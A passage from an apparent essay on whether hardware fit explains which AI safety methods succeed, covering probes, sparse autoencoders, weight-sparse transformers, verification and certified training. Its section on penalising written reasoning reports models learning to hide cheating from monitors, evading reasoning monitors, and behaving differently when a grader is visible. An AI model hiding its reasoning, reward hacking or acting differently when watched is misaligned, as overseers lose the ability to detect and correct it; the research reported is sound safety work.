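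For detecting a property that researchers can already label, the evidence favours probes over sparse autoencoders. Anyone who judged sparse autoencoders by their scaling curves would have predicted the opposite. The hardware lottery doesn't explain the result either, because custom kernels had already dealt with the poor fit between sparse dictionaries and GPUs. Sparse autoencoders could still prove useful for discovering properties that researchers can't yet label.

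### Penalties on written reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning also relies on a proxy. A monitor can count how often the model writes that it is taking a shortcut, such as tampering with a test instead of fixing the program, but the goal is to measure how often it actually takes one. The count tracks the actual rate as long as the model writes down what it is doing, which depends on both its architecture and its training.

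OpenAI showed in 2025 that training can improve a safety measurement without making a model safer. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* (2025), the company used GPT-4o to monitor an unreleased model's reasoning during programming tasks. The model often stated openly that it planned to cheat. When OpenAI penalised it for such statements, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anyone who counted only the open statements would have mistaken this for an improvement in safety.

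Leaving a model's reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for admitting in its final answer to a certain kind of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. If this also happens in large models, ordinary training on answers could make written reasoning less informative, and more of that training would make it worse.

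In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which Mowshowitz quotes, Google describes monitoring written reasoning as one of its most effective techniques. To preserve it, the company avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Mowshowitz thinks such precautions have so far kept direct damage small, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons. Argon can often evade a monitor reading its reasoning when it has an incentive to, although this lowers its performance on hard tasks.

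These results suggest that the bitter lesson only partly applies to this method. Developers can probably catch more misbehavior by spending more compute on reading the reasoning, with better monitors or more of them. But if they use the monitor's verdicts in training, which is the obvious way to turn compute into a better score, the score improves and the method stops working.

### Checks on a claimed gain

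The most direct check on any of these methods is a held-out measure of the safety property, one used neither in training nor in choosing between versions. Gao and colleagues' gold score was one. For written reasoning, it could be the number of shortcuts found in the model's actions. Evaluators can then plot the proxy and the held-out measure against the same compute budgets. If only the proxy keeps improving, the extra compute is not improving safety. However, held-out measures become less reliable with reuse. A team that tries 20 versions of a method and keeps the one with the best held-out score has run a best-of-20 search against that measure, and so has partly selected for its errors.

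When nobody can measure the target, researchers can plant a problem and see whether the method finds it, as Korznikov and colleagues did with known features and Canale did with a backdoor. A method that finds all of 20 independent planted problems could still miss up to 14% of problems of that kind, at 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. If it finds all of 60, it could still miss up to 5%. Researchers should also measure how often the method raises an alarm when there is no problem, since a method that always raises one would detect every planted problem.

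Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes a planted problem that is closer to how real ones might arise. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable training tasks they could find, so they knew it had learned to cheat. In alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, refusing, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. But when a prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible, the researchers could get it to do the things it had refused. The model would have passed a set of tests that left out the grader, however much compute went into running them.

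Comparing a method with a simple baseline is the easiest check, and probably the one researchers skip most often. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post by Kantamneni and colleagues, describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the team tried hard to find a strong alternative. The right baseline depends on the claim. For a method that detects a known property, the baseline is a linear probe with the same labels and as much tuning. If a method seems to work better on larger models, researchers can compare it with the same models without the method, since Ren and colleagues found that many scores rise with scale anyway. To test whether a method's training contributes anything, they can replace the learned parts with random ones.

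The scaling plot should also include the baseline. Suppose a method's detection rate rises smoothly from 60% to 85% as compute grows a thousandfold, while a linear probe reaches 90% with almost no compute. Without the probe on the plot, the method's curve would look like good evidence for giving it a larger budget.

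## Measuring how well a method fits the hardware

A linear probe needs so little compute that its fit with the hardware hardly matters. But low utilisation can make a method that needs more compute too expensive for anyone to use. Engineers can measure utilisation by running the method, or calculate an upper limit from the chip's data sheet before writing any code.

### The roofline model

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them, and the slower of the two sets the pace. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, turned this into a simple model:

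$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I).$$

$P$ is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, $B$ is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and $I$ is the number of operations a method performs for each byte it moves. On a graph, attainable speed rises with $I$ and then levels off at $P$, like the outline of a roof.

According to NVIDIA, its current Rubin GPU performs up to 4,000 trillion operations per second on dense matrices of 16-bit numbers, and its memory supplies 19.2 trillion bytes per second. A method therefore needs to perform about 208 operations for each byte the memory supplies to reach peak speed.

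Multiplying two dense $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations. Each 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves $6n^2$ bytes, which gives $I = n/3$. (This assumes that the chip reads each number from main memory only once. Good software comes close by keeping blocks of numbers in a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units.)

| Operation | Operations per byte | Speed limit (TFLOPS) | Share of peak |
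|---|---|---|---|
| Dense multiplication, $n = 6{,}000$ | 2,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Dense multiplication, $n = 300$ | 100 | 1,920 | 48% |
| One calculation per byte | 1 | 19.2 | 0.48% |

The operation in the last row has a hardware efficiency factor $\eta$ of at most about 0.005 compared with a large matrix multiplication. Better code can raise this limit only by moving less data.

Ordinary methods can also have low values of $I$. When a typical language model writes one token for one user, it uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. Companies raise this number by serving many users at once, so that they use each weight they fetch in more operations. This also helps with longer reasoning, one of the more promising safety methods.

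The limits also shift between chip generations. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis report that Rubin has 2.75 times the bandwidth of its predecessor, Blackwell, but only 1.6 times the speed on 16-bit numbers, which helps methods that move a lot of data. (Their bandwidth figure is 22 trillion bytes per second, as in a preliminary data sheet that NVIDIA issued in June 2026. It would raise the last row of the table to 0.55%.)

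A method's speed depends on the kind of calculation it uses as well as on bandwidth. Rubin reaches 4,000 TFLOPS only in its matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. Its general-purpose units reach 130 TFLOPS on 32-bit numbers, about a thirtieth as much, so a method whose calculations don't come in regular blocks has a much lower maximum speed.

### Missing and badly fitting software

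Even a method that suits the chip needs kernels written for it. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how often existing code fails on a different chip. They sampled more than 60 functions from each of three popular machine-learning libraries and ran the libraries' own tests on an NVIDIA GPU and a Google TPU.

| Library | Functions failing partly or fully on GPU | On TPU |
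|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. One sorting function slowed from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds. But 92% of JAX functions ran faster on the TPU, because Google had developed JAX with TPUs in mind. A researcher who tried an idea in PyTorch on a TPU could therefore have blamed the idea or the chip for a problem in the software.

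Short tests of single functions may exaggerate the slowdown, since a long training run spreads fixed overhead, such as compilation time, over many steps. The failures are harder to dismiss, because the 20 most used PyTorch functions failed on the TPU about as often as the rest, and a newer GPU had almost the same failure rates as an older one.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Triton for MTIA* (2026), engineers automatically generated kernels for Meta's own AI chips, and 94.5% of the operations that ten of the company's models use for inference passed their tests. An unusual safety method might run into more gaps than these existing models did. *Mind the Gap* (2025) lists 13 flaws or inconsistencies on Huawei's chips and 11 on Macs, but only one on NVIDIA's. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) warns of failures that produce no error message, so a researcher would notice only that the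 method was slow. An operation that the TPU software doesn't support may run on the CPU instead, and data whose shape keeps changing may force the software to recompile repeatedly.

Writing the missing kernels is getting easier, though. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that people working with AI agents sped up five operations on an NVIDIA B200 by factors of 1.12 to 29.68 over an established library. Agents working alone did less well. If a method lacks only a kernel, that is now a weaker reason to leave it unused than it was in 2023, but easier kernel writing doesn't help a method that moves too much data.

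### Weight-sparse transformers

The clearest example of a safety method that fits the hardware poorly comes from OpenAI. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes a way to train language models that people can take apart and understand. In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron receives input from thousands of others and tends to respond to many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these mixed responses after training. The OpenAI team tried to prevent the mixing by leaving each neuron only a few connections.

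Each training step begins normally. The optimiser computes an update $\Delta W$ for every weight in a matrix $W$, including the weights that are currently zero. The program then keeps the $k$ weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \text{Top}_k(W + \Delta W).$$

A zero weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. Training starts with a dense model and usually lowers $k$ steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The program also keeps only the strongest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

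The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks for them. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the team then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A pruning program learned an on-off switch for every neuron and channel, balancing task errors against the number of parts left on. It held the parts that were off at their average activation.

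At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model depended on it.

Some circuits are small enough to draw, such as the one for quotation marks, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records whether it is single or double, and a later attention head copies that record to the place where the text has to close. A circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so the team predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model miscount. The prediction was correct, and long lists also made dense models of similar ability miscount. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence of understanding than finding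 a small circuit. But the team studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day to study.

Using more compute had mixed results. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability. Training on more text made the model better at predicting code but generally made its circuits larger. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this as an unsolved problem.

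### Where the extra compute goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. They don't say how much each cause contributes, but their appendix on scaling has enough detail to estimate this roughly.

| Cause | Why it costs compute | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros calculated anyway | Dense kernels multiply by every zero weight | Kernels that skip zeros |
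| Data movement | Nonzero weights are scattered, while GPUs fetch and multiply whole blocks | Different chips, in part |
| Dense gradients | Training computes an update for every weight, including the zeros | Approximate or less frequent updates |
| Harder optimisation | Many neurons stop responding, and training has to start dense | Better training methods |

In the sparsest models, 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, so multiplying by them has no effect on the result. Developers still perform these multiplications because GPUs are much faster at multiplying full matrices than at skipping the zeros. A GPU's matrix units multiply blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers, and at this sparsity a block of that size would contain only about 33 nonzero weights.

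The alternative is to skip the zeros and use the general-purpose units. On NVIDIA's H100, these supply about 60 TFLOPS, compared with 989 from the matrix units. If nothing else slowed them down, skipping zeros would be faster once fewer than 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, which suggests that handling scattered data slows the computation by about another factor of six. If running time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a kernel that matches a dense one when 1% of the weights are nonzero would be about ten times faster than the dense one when only 1 in 1,000 are. Software alone might therefore make the sparsest models run ten times faster on existing GPUs.

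Training would gain much less. Each step involves three large matrix multiplications: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back through the layers and one to work out the weight updates. Only the first two use the sparse weights, so even if those took no time, training could become at most three times faster. Only a few of the updates matter in the end, but the program has to compute them all to determine which weights to keep. The optimiser's running averages of past gradients are dense too, and the models learned noticeably worse when the team kept only the most important averages.

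The method is harder to optimise for reasons that have little to do with chips, since it would waste neurons on any machine. Some of the remaining inefficiency came from the team's decision to leave faster kernels out of training, because using them would have required restructuring the code in ways that slowed down experiments. Existing software often influences research in this way, although here the researchers knew they were giving up speed.

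### Whether better chips would close the gap

Hooker's explanation suggests that weight-sparse models might do much better on chips designed for them. But Gao and colleagues argue that dense multiplication has a physical advantage that no chip design can remove.

On a chip built for dense matrices, numbers pass between neighbouring arithmetic units in a fixed pattern, so the wires are short and each number gets used many times. With scattered weights, the chip has to send each one individually from memory to the right unit. The wiring for this takes up space that could hold arithmetic units, so even a chip designed entirely for sparse models would do fewer useful calculations for its size than a dense chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

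The physical argument is convincing that a sparse chip would do fewer useful calculations per dollar than a dense chip, but it doesn't establish how many fewer, so a sparse chip could still make sparse models much cheaper to run. Suppose it did only a tenth as many. By skipping 999 of every 1,000 multiplications, it would still run the sparsest models at a hundredth of the cost of a dense chip that performs them all. If such a model cost 1,000 times as much to run as a comparable dense model, the sparse chip would reduce that to 10 times.

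*Beyond Moore's Law* gives Anton as an example of how much specialised hardware can achieve. This machine, built for scientific simulation in 2008, was 500 times faster at its task than the general-purpose computers of the time. A sparse chip, however, would have to compete with GPUs, which are already highly specialised for dense matrices.

The main commercial evidence comes from Cerebras, a company whose very large chips keep memory next to the arithmetic units. According to *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024), its CS-3 system starts each calculation when data arrives, so it can exploit zeros in any pattern. Cerebras used an earlier system to remove 83.8% of the main weights from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The resulting model needed a third as many calculations at inference as the original and predicted text equally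 well.

The Cerebras result shows that chips can make use of scattered zeros, but it's weak evidence about OpenAI's models. Cerebras kept about one weight in six, compared with OpenAI's one in 1,000, and was aiming for efficiency rather than interpretability. Its pruned model also had more training than the dense one. The threefold reduction is in the number of operations, which doesn't establish how much faster the model runs. *SPDF* (2023) does include measured speeds, in a plot reproduced from a 2021 Cerebras talk, but the plot covers a single matrix multiplication.

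Academic designs offer some further support. The survey *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two modified matrix units that handle zeros in any position. One outperformed NVIDIA's sparse units on pruned language models, and the other improved on the first with less extra hardware.

Commercial support for sparsity has moved in the opposite direction. Earlier NVIDIA chips could run up to twice as fast if at least two of every four neighbouring weights were zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. Gao and colleagues usually got a smaller speedup when they tried it. The pattern also makes ordinary models less accurate. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that imposing it on a Qwen3 model cut accuracy on reasoning tasks from 54.0% to 15.3%. Removing only two of every eight weights kept accuracy at 51.6%, but standard software then ran the model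 as if it were dense.

Support for 2:4 sparsity is disappearing, perhaps partly as a result. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) notes in its references that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed its 2:4 kernels in early 2026. SemiAnalysis says that Rubin replaces the feature with a different technique. The 2:4 pattern saves at most half the work, so it could not have helped OpenAI's sparsest models much. But its decline gives chip designers less reason to attempt anything more ambitious, which is the kind of feedback Hooker described.

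### Whether the circuits are faithful

A more serious objection is that sparse models' circuits may be misleading even when they look interpretable. In 2026, a researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories in English and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but several tests suggested that these circuits don't always show what the full model is doing.

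In one test, the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, a nonsense rule it had never learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about 10 parts. Pruning may therefore also produce false explanations of rules the model does use.

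Another test used sentences such as "when Peter was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two names always belonged to people of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name. When both names were of the same sex, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they used this shortcut instead of the model's rule of matching the pronoun to the first name. Some neurons also had different meanings in the full model and the circuit.

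The replication set the disabled parts to zero, whereas the original set them to their average activation. This change gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. OpenAI's circuits could therefore be more reliable, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs also fall short of the strictest tests. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), based on both dense and weight-sparse models, supports the general warning in its title.

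These results count against the pruning program more than against sparse training. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* avoids pruning altogether. It uses a language model to describe when each weight matters, then checks the description on new text. This method could interpret 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. A fuller version, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), explains that the approach doesn't require anyone to choose a behaviour in advance. Sparse models therefore seem to have a real advantage, but most of their weights remain unexplained.

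### Cheaper ways to get the same benefit

Developers are unlikely to replace their best models with weight-sparse ones, so researchers have since tried to apply the idea to dense models. Gao and colleagues began by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In two early tests, changing one understandable channel in the sparse model moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction, though the effect was weaker in one.

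Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model. They take a weight matrix $W$ from a finished dense model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. For typical activations $h$ inside the model, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2$$

while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others, so researchers can switch it off and observe the effect.

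When this method replaced one matrix at a time, in models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, it reproduced the original model as accurately as its rivals while using less than 1% as much data. Its circuits also needed fewer connections. Replacing every attention and MLP matrix at once is harder because the errors accumulate, and the experiments did this only for the small GPT-2 model, after further training of the nonzero entries. The program ranks units by estimated importance instead of searching for the best combination, which probably leaves less room for the false circuits that the replication found.

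Another approach makes activations sparse and leaves the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) to be active at once. Given a short description of what a neuron responded to, a language model correctly predicted 87% of the time whether it would be active in new text, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons.

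The sparse model's MLP layers were eight times as wide as those of the dense model it matched. The wider layers need substantially more compute, but the increase is far below the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues report for sparse weights. The comparison is loose, because Korznikov and colleagues used a different test of interpretability and left the attention layers dense. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) also aims to reduce the computing resources that interpretable layers need. If such designs work at larger sizes, researchers could get much of the benefit of sparse weights on existing chips, and the poor fit between sparse weights and those chips would matter less.

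### How much of the method's position is accidental

Part of the penalty is accidental, meaning that better software or plausible chips could remove it. For running the sparsest models, software may remove a factor of ten and suitable chips perhaps another ten, though nobody has demonstrated the gain from chips. For training, the accidental part is a factor of about three at most, unless someone also solves the problem of dense gradients. Even in the optimistic case, weight-sparse models remain well behind dense ones, so hardware alone doesn't explain why developers of the most capable models don't use them.

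Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have the more modest goal of building an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and studying it for patterns that also occur in larger models. GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train, so a sparse equivalent would take between $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$ if the penalty stayed the same at that size. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre list 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined peak of $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training the sparse model on these GPUs at 40% utilisation would take between six days and two months.

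A large AI company could afford to build a large sparse model today, even though current chips would spend nearly all their computation on zeros. Two problems that better chips would not directly solve are stronger reasons to hold back: nobody knows how to keep a sparse model that large interpretable, and current pruning methods can produce false explanations.

It could still help indirectly. Researchers solve problems like these by running many experiments, and a 100- to 1,000-fold penalty limits how many they can run and how large the models can be, especially at universities. The method therefore seems to be marginal mostly because of its own unsolved problems and the physical advantage of dense multiplication. The hardware lottery probably contributes mainly by slowing the work that would show whether those problems can be solved.

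## Cases in which a hardware or software obstacle was removed

Weight-sparse transformers still run on chips that suit them badly, so nobody knows how well they would do on more suitable ones. For a few other methods, the obstacle has largely been removed, so it is possible to check whether they then recovered, as the hardware lottery predicts. These cases are the best available evidence on the hardware lottery, because without them we could only guess what would happen. They aren't controlled experiments, though, because researchers usually improve a method while adapting it to new hardware, which makes it hard to tell how much of a recovery the hardware caused.

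### Neural-network verification

A neural-network verifier might try to prove that an image classifier will still give the right answer if an attacker changes each pixel by any amount up to 1/255 of its full range. Testing can cover many of these altered images but never all of them.

Many networks apply the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ to each neuron, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If the sign of each neuron's input is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But if the inputs to $n$ neurons can be either positive or negative within the region, a verifier has up to $2^n$ combinations to check.

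*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. The program searches for an input that breaks the property being checked, and temporarily lets neurons violate the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits the problem into a neuron's two cases only after repairing that neuron five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the property holds.

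Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones that consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Earlier tools had verified networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. But Reluplex was slow. It took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one property on 41 of the networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

Later verifiers mostly use branch and bound. They calculate a guaranteed lower bound on how far the network stays from a wrong answer. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. If not, they split an undecided neuron into its two cases and repeat the calculation for each. Early versions calculated the bounds by linear programming, which gives fairly tight results but could not use GPUs, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*.

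A method called CROWN does suit GPUs. When a neuron's input $x$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, CROWN traps the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha x \;\leq\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\leq\; \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The program starts at the output and combines these lines layer by layer until it has a bound that depends only on the network's input. Every allowed value of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust $\alpha$ by gradient ascent to find a tighter one. The work is almost all matrix multiplication, much like backpropagation, and a GPU can process thousands of branches together.

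*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of the linear programming with bounds of this kind. Its verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic one that used linear programming, and up to 3 times faster than the best recent ones. It still occasionally needed linear programming to detect branches whose assumptions contradicted each other, because the new bounds left out the assumptions made at each split. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a term for each split, with an adjustable weight $\beta$. Their verifier was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

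GPUs were only part of the reason for this improvement. The new bounds were also often tighter, because the program could improve its estimates for the middle layers, whereas linear programming kept those estimates fixed. Researchers had also replaced the part of the method that was poorly suited to the hardware. Exact verification recovered, but linear programming mostly did not, and verifiers now use linear programming in a supporting role.

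### How far verification has come

Verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems, and each team chooses from several rented machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the techniques described above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including all 186 on ACAS Xu, each with a time limit of under two minutes. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning team had proposed 7 of the 24 main-track benchmarks, which may have helped its score.

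The same results help to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware, and they suggest that GPUs matter mainly for larger networks. nnenum, a verifier that runs only on CPUs, solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit. Better algorithms and a machine with many CPU cores were therefore enough to solve nearly all the problems on the networks that took Reluplex hours. But nnenum solved none of the VGG16 problems. The eight highest-scoring tools all ran on the machine with a GPU, although one of them did most of its work on the CPU.

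Speedups don't remove the underlying difficulty, which is that each undecided neuron can double the number of combinations to check. In the worst case, a thousandfold speedup lets a verifier handle only about ten more undecided neurons, because $2^{10}$ is roughly 1,000. Verifiers usually avoid the worst case, since settling one neuron often settles others. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to decide the rest. For 300 neurons, that reduces $2^{300}$ combinations to about $2^{30}$, or a billion. But this reduction depends on the structure of the network and the property being verified, and faster hardware doesn't guarantee it.

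Transformers are harder to verify than VGG16 because they contain more kinds of nonlinear calculation. The competition includes two image transformers, each with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The designers left out the easiest properties and most of those with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties in the benchmark. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but with so few counterexamples in the set, a false proof was unlikely to be caught, and the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

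Even a language model that is small by current standards, with a billion parameters, is 13,000 times larger than these transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets closer to that size with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. When the researchers doubled the method's error margin, it certified 40% of cases at one size of change. When they multiplied the margin by 1.5 instead, it certified 54%, but some of those certificates were false. The doubled margin produced no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is encouraging, but testing doesn't prove that the margin is always large enough.

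Memory is another obstacle, and it is partly a software one because standard verifiers keep all of a network's weights on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used a technique from the training of large models to spread the weights over two GPUs. On wide networks, this cut peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable $\alpha$ values, which the technique does not spread across GPUs, took up more memory than the weights.

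Even with unlimited memory, a verifier would need an exactly specified set of inputs to check. It is easy to specify small changes to pixels, but not all the ways of asking for something harmful. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has an adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve a text's meaning.

Researchers work around this in one competition benchmark by verifying a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters rather than the language model itself. The language model turns a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the classifier over the smallest box that contains all the lists. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence produces, and a proof does not cover paraphrases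 that fall outside the box.

### Certified training

Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify. Adversarial training uses the worst input an attack finds, while certified training uses a guaranteed upper limit on the loss over the whole region of allowed inputs. Lowering that limit makes the network provably more robust.

The simplest limits come from intervals. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ and each input lies between $l$ and $u$, the outputs lie between

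$$W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. This takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer, so it is cheap on a GPU, but the intervals quickly become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds the two results. The sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, because it ignores the fact that both results depend on the same inputs. CROWN keeps track of this and gets the exact answer.

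*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) found that training with tighter bounds led to networks with worse certified robustness than training with loose intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes the same pattern for accuracy on ordinary images. Both results are unexpected, since training with tighter bounds penalises fewer dangers that don't exist and so ought to produce better networks.

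Interval training is a crude method, but it surely benefited from running fast on GPUs, which leaves more compute for larger networks and longer training runs. Its success therefore looks like a hardware lottery. But if speed were the whole explanation, tighter bounds should still give better networks whenever researchers have enough compute to train with them. CROWN bounds also run well on GPUs, as the progress in verification shows.

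Researchers instead put most of the blame on optimisation. Gradient-based training works best when the loss changes gradually as the weights change. With tighter bounds, the loss can jump. For instance, a common version of CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $u$ is greater than $-l$, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to $u$, and a small change in the weights raises $u$ from 0.99 to 1.01. The lower line changes from 0 to $x$, so the lowest value the bound allows drops from 0 to −1. The interval bound for the same neuron runs from 0 to $u$, so it hardly changes.

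The best evidence that jumps in the loss make tight bounds hard to train with is that smoothing the loss helps. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* evens out the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which makes tight bounds usable in training. The chips and the bounds stay the same, so the improvement must come from easier optimisation. However, averaging over many random changes takes extra computation, which could still keep the method out of use.

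The same family of bounds therefore did better than the alternatives in verification but worse in training, even though both ran on the same kind of chip. In verification, the weights are fixed, so a tighter bound can only help. In training, the bound also has to guide the weights towards a good solution, and the loose one does this better. The bounds' fit with GPUs alone does not explain this difference.

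Certified training still performs much worse than adversarial training. Ladner and colleagues list results for some of the best current certified networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, the better of two networks classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly and is provably robust on 35%. The best adversarially trained model of Bartoldson and colleagues resisted attacks of that size on 74% of images. The comparison is loose because the 35% is proven while the 74% only reflects the attacks that were tried, and the training budgets were very different. Still, a developer who cares about performance has a reason to prefer adversarial training.

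Slow verification explains little of that deficit, because the verifier ran out of time on only about 1% of the images. It matters more for smaller pixel changes. At 2/255, a wider network had a lower certified accuracy than a narrower one (60% against 66%), but the verifier also timed out on more of its images (14% against 7%), so the wider network might be more robust. A faster verifier would show which one is, and progress in verification could therefore still change which training method looks best.

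### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Without some such protection, a language model may memorise and repeat a person's Social Security number. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. Training is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

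$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the model would have been almost as likely to turn out the same way without the record.

The usual way to achieve this is to modify ordinary training. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the program updates the weights using

$$\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right].$$

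It shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to limit how far any one record can move the weights, then adds random noise proportional to $C$ to hide each record's remaining influence.

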